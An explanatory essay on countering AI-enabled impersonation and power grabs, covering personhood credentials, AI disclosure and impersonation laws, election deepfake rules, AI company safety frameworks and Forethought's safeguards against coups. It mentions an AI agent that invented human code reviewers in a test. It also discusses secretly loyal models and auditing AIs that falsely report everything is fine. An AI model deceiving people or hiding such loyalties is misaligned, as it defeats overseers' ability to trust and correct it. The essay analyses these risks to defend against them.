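Personhood credentials could help a forum's operators check whether 200 new members are 200 different people, which a callback can't do. Each credential would give an account digital proof that it belongs to a real person, without revealing which one.

An issuer first has to check that the applicant is a person who hasn't enrolled before. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes systems that scan applicants' irises or rely on existing members to vouch for them. In Proof of Humanity, applicants upload a video and an approved member confirms them. Others then have time to object that the applicant isn't human or already has an account, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023).

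Once enrolled, the holder can use the credential on many websites. *Personhood credentials* (2024), an earlier proposal with the same main title, relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that they have a valid credential without showing it. The holder's software can combine a secret in the credential with the website's name to produce a code. The code is always the same for that person on that website, so the website can refuse a second account. Other websites get different codes, so they can't compare them to track the holder.

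Personhood credentials would make AI swarms more expensive, because an operator with 200 false personas would need 200 credentials. They wouldn't stop a real person from posting AI-written text or falsely claiming to be a chief executive, since fraudsters can get credentials too.

The operator could also buy or steal credentials. If people sold theirs for $50 each, 200 would cost $10,000, which would deter a prankster but not a government. Short expiry dates would help a little because the operator would have to keep paying, but honest users would also have to renew more often.

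Exclusion is a more serious objection. Some people have no identity documents, no smartphone or no one to vouch for them, and others have good reasons not to give a company an iris scan. They lose little if a credential is optional, but if websites require one for posting, applying for jobs or contacting officials, people who can't get one lose much of their public voice.

Issuers would then have a lot of power. A government that was the only issuer could refuse credentials to its critics. It could also issue them for invented people. The privacy protections would make these fakes hard to find, because a website can't see who is behind a credential. In a country with ten million adults, 10,000 invented citizens would increase the total by only 0.1%.

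Several issuers would make it harder for any one of them to silence people, but would weaken the limit on accounts. With five independent issuers, one person could get five credentials, so 40 people could run the 200 personas. The proposal is probably most useful where a forum or platform offers the credential as one optional sign of trust among several.

### Cost, and who is left exposed

| Measure | Main cost | Who benefits most | Who is likely to miss out |
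|---|---|---|---|
| Callback or code word | A few minutes | Anyone with a known contact | People who are rushed or isolated |
| Second approver | Staff time | Companies with several finance staff | Sole traders, people living alone |
| Payment delay | Late genuine payments | Customers of banks that offer it | People paying by faster or irreversible methods |
| Commercial detector | Fees, setup and false alarms | Banks and large companies | Small firms |
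| Signed media | New equipment and software | News organisations, public figures | Witnesses with older devices |
| Personhood credential | Enrolment and some privacy | Forums and platforms | People who can't enrol |

Language also affects who gets protection. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) cites a test in which eleven academic detectors had error rates of 40% to 50% on social-media audio in 14 languages. Chandra and colleagues found that retrained audio detectors were about seven percentage points less accurate on other languages than on English. A small firm that relied on a free detector might therefore get hardly any protection, especially outside the English-speaking world.

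Large organisations aren't all well protected either. In a survey by Pindrop, only 10% of security leaders said their organisations had defences built specifically for deepfakes, according to Help Net Security's *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*. Pindrop sells such defences. The figure may also leave out companies that rely on a strict callback rule, and these could well be safer than companies with a detector and no rule.

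If big companies improve their procedures, fraudsters may turn to small suppliers and individuals. A family can agree on a code word for free, and a customer can ring the number on the back of her bank card. But fraudsters will try to stop people from thinking of these checks by telling them that their savings are at risk or that their daughter is in danger.

Banks are in the best position to help, because they can act as the second approver for people who don't have one. A bank could hold a customer's first large payment to a new account for a day and let her name a relative to confirm it. This would protect her even if she believed the caller. It would also delay some payments for house purchases and family emergencies. The relative would have some power over her money, so she should be able to choose someone else or turn the check off after a waiting period.

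## Laws, company policies and proposals to keep power spread

Callbacks and payment delays protect only the people who use them. Laws can go further by placing duties on whoever makes a fake, on the company whose model produced it and on the phone network that carried it. Most of the rules so far deal with impersonation and disclosure, while measures to stop a few people from using AI to seize power are mostly still proposals.

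### Who has to disclose what

The European Union's AI Act has some of the broadest disclosure rules. Its Article 50 sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains these duties. Providers must design chatbots, agents and avatars so that people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate. Deployers must label deepfakes in a way people can see or hear without special software, and must label AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health.

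These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments described in Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

Article 50 also leaves a lot out. Someone who makes and posts a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity is outside the Act, unless they regularly earn money this way. AI-generated text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The false research organisation behind the "Dark Clark" operation hired real people to write its reports, so similar reports in the EU might not need a label, even though readers would know just as little about who was paying for them.

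The European Commission's *Article 50* exempts AI systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes. Police could therefore use a chatbot that poses as a child to catch abusers. Most people would probably support that, but the exemption gives the state a permission to deceive that companies and citizens don't have.

AI agents raise a newer problem because they contact people who never chose to use them. The National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines from May would require an agent to identify itself as an AI to these people too, and that calling itself an "assistant" would not be enough. An agent that invented human code reviewers, as Mythos 5 did in the UK test, would fail this standard. The Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July and reminded companies that they can follow a voluntary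 code of practice to show compliance (European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026)).

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* took effect on 1 April 2024. It forbids anyone in commerce to pose as a government body, a business or one of their officers, or to falsely claim a connection with them. The rule applies whether or not the impostor uses AI, so it covers both an AI clone of a chief executive and a caller who falsely claims to be from a bank.

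The rule doesn't cover someone who poses as the victim's grandson, though other fraud laws do. In 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, citing deepfakes as a reason. It also asked whether companies should be liable for supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, impostors will use, but later decided not to pursue that proposal for the time being. A voice-cloning company is much easier to find than its customers, so supplier liability might have stopped more fraud. It would also have given suppliers a reason to turn away any customer who looked risky.

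The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone calls. On 8 February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the existing law on robocalls (Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Increased Focus on AI* (2024)). A caller therefore needs the recipient's consent to use one, except in an emergency or under another exemption, as the law firm Lerman Senter explains. The ruling doesn't require callers with consent to disclose that the voice is AI-generated. The FCC proposed such a requirement in August 2024, and a bill in Congress would create one for robocalls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*.

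China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, also put duties on platforms. AI services must add a noticeable label and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users about content that seems AI-generated, even if the person who posted it didn't say so.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | In force since | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers and professional users | Tell people about AI, mark its output and label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
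| FTC impersonation rule | Anyone in US commerce | Don't pose as a government body or business | 1 April 2024 | Refunds and up to $53,088 per violation (2025 figure) |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | Callers | Get consent first | 8 February 2024 | FCC fines and private lawsuits |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Add visible and hidden labels | 1 September 2025 | Set by other Chinese laws |

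In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a bill that would give everyone a right over realistic copies of their own face, body and voice, similar to an author's copyright. A person could demand that a platform remove a deepfake without having to prove that it had deceived anyone. Parody and satire would remain legal. The right would help people who can find the fake and know whom to contact, but it would do little for an accountant who has just wired money to a fake chief executive, because the right belongs to the real chief executive and the money is already gone.

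### What enforcement has achieved

The FTC (2026) reports that by June 2026 it had brought a dozen actions under its impersonation rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. The amount obtained in two years of enforcement equals about 2% of the $3.5 billion that people reported losing to impostors in 2025. Reported losses to people posing as government bodies rose from $789 million in 2024 to about $920 million in 2025, and losses to people posing as businesses rose from $866 million to nearly $1 billion.

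Losses might have risen even faster without the rule. But the cases suggest that it reaches firms with names and customers in the US. The defendants the FTC lists include such firms that sold health insurance and debt relief while allegedly pretending to be connected to the government or to large companies. A caller in another country with a cloned voice and a spoofed phone number is much harder to sue.

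In its best-known case, the FCC fined Steve Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the fake Biden calls. The FCC found that the calls displayed a false caller ID in order to defraud and cause harm, so a human mimic who did the same could have received the same fine.

The FCC then referred Kramer's case to the Justice Department, as it does with unpaid fines. The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025) lists ten such cases, the oldest from 2018. Neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any penalties under the robocall law in 2024. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

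The agency had more success with Lingo Telecom, the phone company that had carried the calls. It proposed fining Lingo $2 million for failing to authenticate the caller ID properly, and the company settled for $1 million. A phone company can't easily disappear, because it needs the regulator's permission to stay in business.

Low collections don't prove that the rules failed. Complaints to the FCC about misleading caller ID fell from about 53,800 in 2020 to 29,200 in 2024. Phone companies may have become better at blocking these calls, or people may have stopped reporting them.

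### Why the rules bind honest users more

A company that wants to obey the law will label its videos even if the chance of a fine is small, because it has a reputation and assets to lose, but fraudsters have already decided to break much more serious laws. The New York group may have made about $64,500 per company it approached, which is more than the FTC's maximum penalty for a single violation. Each fake message or call might count as a separate violation, but the threat of prison probably matters more to such a group than a fine.

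Scams that earn little per contact are different. If the average contact brings in $4, even a one-in-13,000 chance of paying the maximum penalty for that contact would offset the revenue. The fine is already large enough to deter these callers, so raising it would achieve little, and tracing more of them and collecting what they owe would achieve more.

Labels can also change how people see unlabelled content. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 videos are AI-generated, and 50 of those are meant to deceive. If a new law leads everyone but the deceivers to label their AI videos, 9,050 videos remain unlabelled. The chance that an unlabelled video is AI-generated falls from 10% to about 0.55%, so viewers may relax. But the chance that it is one of the 50 deceptive videos rises slightly, from 0.50% to about 0.55%.

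The labels still help a viewer who would otherwise have mistaken one of the 950 honest videos for a real recording. Machine-readable marks may also catch deceivers who use an ordinary commercial service and don't know the mark is there. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can avoid both the labels and the marks.

### Election deepfakes and free speech

More than half of US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Texas was one of the first, making it a crime in 2019 to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result, with a penalty of up to a year in jail. The false accusations against James Talarico appeared within that window, two weeks before the election, but researchers attributed them to a Russian operation, whose staff had little reason to fear a Texas court. The law also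 may not apply to a video of an invented accuser, because it covers videos that seem to show a real person doing something they didn't do.

Candidates and their supporters are easier for a state to identify and fine, because they register with the authorities and buy their advertisements from broadcasters. Most of the money spent on AI ads in the 2026 midterms went to ads that didn't disclose their use of AI. Disclosure laws could change this, but the labels might reduce the effect only of fake quotations. In experiments, they made no clear difference to the effect of policy arguments.

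The main objection is that these laws restrict political speech. In 2024, California went further than many states with a law against materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a fake Kamala Harris voice, sued. The law allowed parody only with a disclaimer so large that Kohls said it would fill his whole screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down a related law on platforms because it conflicted with a federal statute that shields them from liability for what users post.

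Critics of such laws also worry about who decides what is deceptive. A government that controls the prosecutors could go after its opponents' exaggerations and ignore its own. A small campaign that wins in court may still have spent its money on lawyers and missed the election. A vague law against deception could therefore help incumbents.

Supporters reply that a fake released the night before a vote leaves a candidate almost no time to correct it. They add that posing as a candidate is different from expressing an opinion about one.

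Both sides have a point, and a narrow law can meet most of the objection. It could cover false information about how or when to vote, and fake recordings that a reasonable viewer would take for a candidate's real words. Enforcing it wouldn't require anyone to judge whether a candidate is a radical or a crook. The EU's lighter duty for satire also avoids the problem of the screen-filling disclaimer, because it lets artists disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

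### What AI companies track and forbid

AI companies have two sets of rules that affect persuasion. Safety frameworks specify which capabilities a company tests for and what protections it needs before releasing a model. Usage policies set out what customers may do with the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability, alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy, but the company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

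Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. The category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's safety framework in 2025 had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion, though its usage policy banned influence operations. In August 2025, Anthropic relaxed its general ban on campaign and lobbying content but still banned using its models to deceive or target voters.

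The experiments partly support OpenAI's decision. AI's effect on opinions mostly fades within months, and campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to chatbots. That doesn't look like immediate or irreversible harm. But post-training can make a model much more persuasive without its users knowing. A company that measures persuasion before each release would at least notice a large increase.

It also matters whether a company covers a risk in its safety framework or its usage policy. A result under the framework can delay a release, while a usage policy applies only once customers have the model. OpenAI has banned many operators under its policies, but they can move to another supplier. A usage policy also gives little protection against the company that wrote it, because closing customer accounts would not stop a chief executive from using an internal model to win political power.

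### Rules against AI help with seizing power

Forethought proposes rules for how companies and governments use AI. Many would go into model specs, the documents that describe how a company trains its models to behave. AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or build a secret loyalty into a new model. Contracts between governments and suppliers would contain similar limits, which neither side could remove alone.

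In the military, no single person should be able to command enough AI systems to carry out a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from more than one, as payments do under a two-person rule. This would also protect against impersonation, because a cloned voice of the president would no longer be enough to send an order.

Telling AI to follow the law is least helpful when people disagree about what the law is. Forethought admits that it isn't clear how a system should respond when different parties make contradictory claims. In a constitutional crisis, a president might insist that an order is legal while a court says it isn't, and each might accuse the other of forging documents. A rule that military robots do nothing until both agree would stop the president from using them, but would also let a plotter disable an army by manufacturing a dispute.

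Rules also don't help if somebody has secretly trained the model to ignore them. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to look for hidden objectives, with access to the model's internals, its training data and preferably the code and its full history. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Even the most senior executives would need someone else's permission to use a version without safeguards.

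The company could also calculate a short code from the finished model and store it in several places. If anyone later altered the model, its code would no longer match the stored copies. This catches tampering after training but not a secret loyalty that the chief executive's own team put in during training, so it can't replace the audit. The audit can also fail if the auditors rely on the company's AI and that AI shares the secret loyalty, because it can report that everything is fine.

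Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having sold a secretly loyal system. With one supplier, the chance that a plotter controls all the army's AI is 5%. With three, the chance that all three systems are compromised is about one in 8,000 (0.05³), but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14% (1 − 0.95³).

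That matters because a coup may need only part of the army. If the other two-thirds of the robots stand by during the crisis, having three suppliers makes a coup more likely. The government would have to plan in advance for the honest systems to defend the constitution, which again raises the problem of deciding who is breaking it. Several suppliers are safer than one only if their systems can also watch and stop each other.

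A further objection is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup can abolish the safeguards first. Forethought accepts that this could happen to many safeguards, but replies that removing some of them, such as government oversight and contractual limits, requires more than one person's agreement. Leaders may also never consider a coup if they don't see a clear opportunity. Abolishing a rule in public at least warns everyone else, though the warning helps only if they still have the power to react.

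The burden of safeguards may be a bigger obstacle than open hostility to them. Code reviews and separate teams slow a company down, and executives racing competitors will want to drop them. This is why Forethought strongly emphasizes designing safeguards that burden companies little.

### Sharing the best models or restricting them

Because wide access also helps criminals and hostile states, Forethought recommends different access for different capabilities:

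| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Weapons development | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then more users |
| AI research | The company's employees and auditors |
| Strategy | Usually the public, otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

This list has no separate entry for persuasion. Restricting the most advanced models would probably do little to prevent ordinary fraud. Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, passes as human in short conversations, and free software can clone a voice well enough to fool a voiceprint system. The New York group's alleged scheme needed a convincing call and a believable lawyer, neither of which requires the most advanced model.

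A much more persuasive future AI model could change this. Scammers might use it to take $5,000 from people who now lose nothing, and a supplier can't take it back once people have downloaded it. But keeping it secret would give its owners the one-sided advantage that was so valuable in the models of competing elites. Sharing it with every political party would remove most of that advantage, but wouldn't help fraud victims if the model leaked.

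The trade-off depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that wide access adds $5 billion a year to fraud losses and that a successful coup would do $50 trillion of damage. Wide access would then be worth it if it cut the annual chance of a successful coup by more than one in 10,000. People who think coups are very unlikely will doubt that it could cut the risk even that much, while people who share Forethought's fears will expect a far larger reduction. Fraud losses also fall on particular people, often old or poor, who may reasonably object to paying for everyone else's protection. A government that favours wide access could respond by making banks refund more of these losses.

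Access through a monitored account is a compromise between publishing a model and withholding it. The supplier can cut off a fraudster and still serve thousands of independent users. But the supplier also decides who counts as trustworthy. It could refuse a journalist who investigates the company, or a government could pressure it to refuse the opposition. Independent auditors could check these refusals, and customers could switch suppliers if there were several good ones.

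### The surveillance objection

Some plots to seize power can be spotted only across many AI sessions, because each request on its own might look like ordinary lobbying or security work. Forethought therefore suggests that companies keep logs of AI use and review them for suspicious patterns. It also suggests that AI systems could alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

Such a system would mostly flag innocent people if it were applied to everyone. If 100 million people use a chatbot each day and the system wrongly flags one in a million, it will raise 100 false alarms a day, many of them about novelists, students and people making bad jokes. The records would also be useful to the kind of ruler they are supposed to stop. Under China's labelling rules, an AI service may supply content without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for it, but must record who received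 it and keep that record for at least six months. The record could help the police find a fraudster, or someone who made a video mocking an official.

Forethought replies, in part, that the closest monitoring belongs in high-stakes settings such as military systems and AI research. If 5,000 people work in those settings, the same error rate would produce about one false alarm every 200 days, which investigators could examine properly. These people also have far more power to abuse than an ordinary user. Reports about them would have to go to several bodies, including the legislature and opposition parties, because a report sent only to the president is useless when the president is the suspect.

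This reply works less well for fraud and influence operations, because their operators look like ordinary customers and companies can't find them without examining some ordinary accounts. Companies could intrude less by starting from outside evidence, such as a victim's report or a known fake website, and by deleting unrelated records quickly. But they would miss some operators, who might go on to deceive people whom wider surveillance would have protected.
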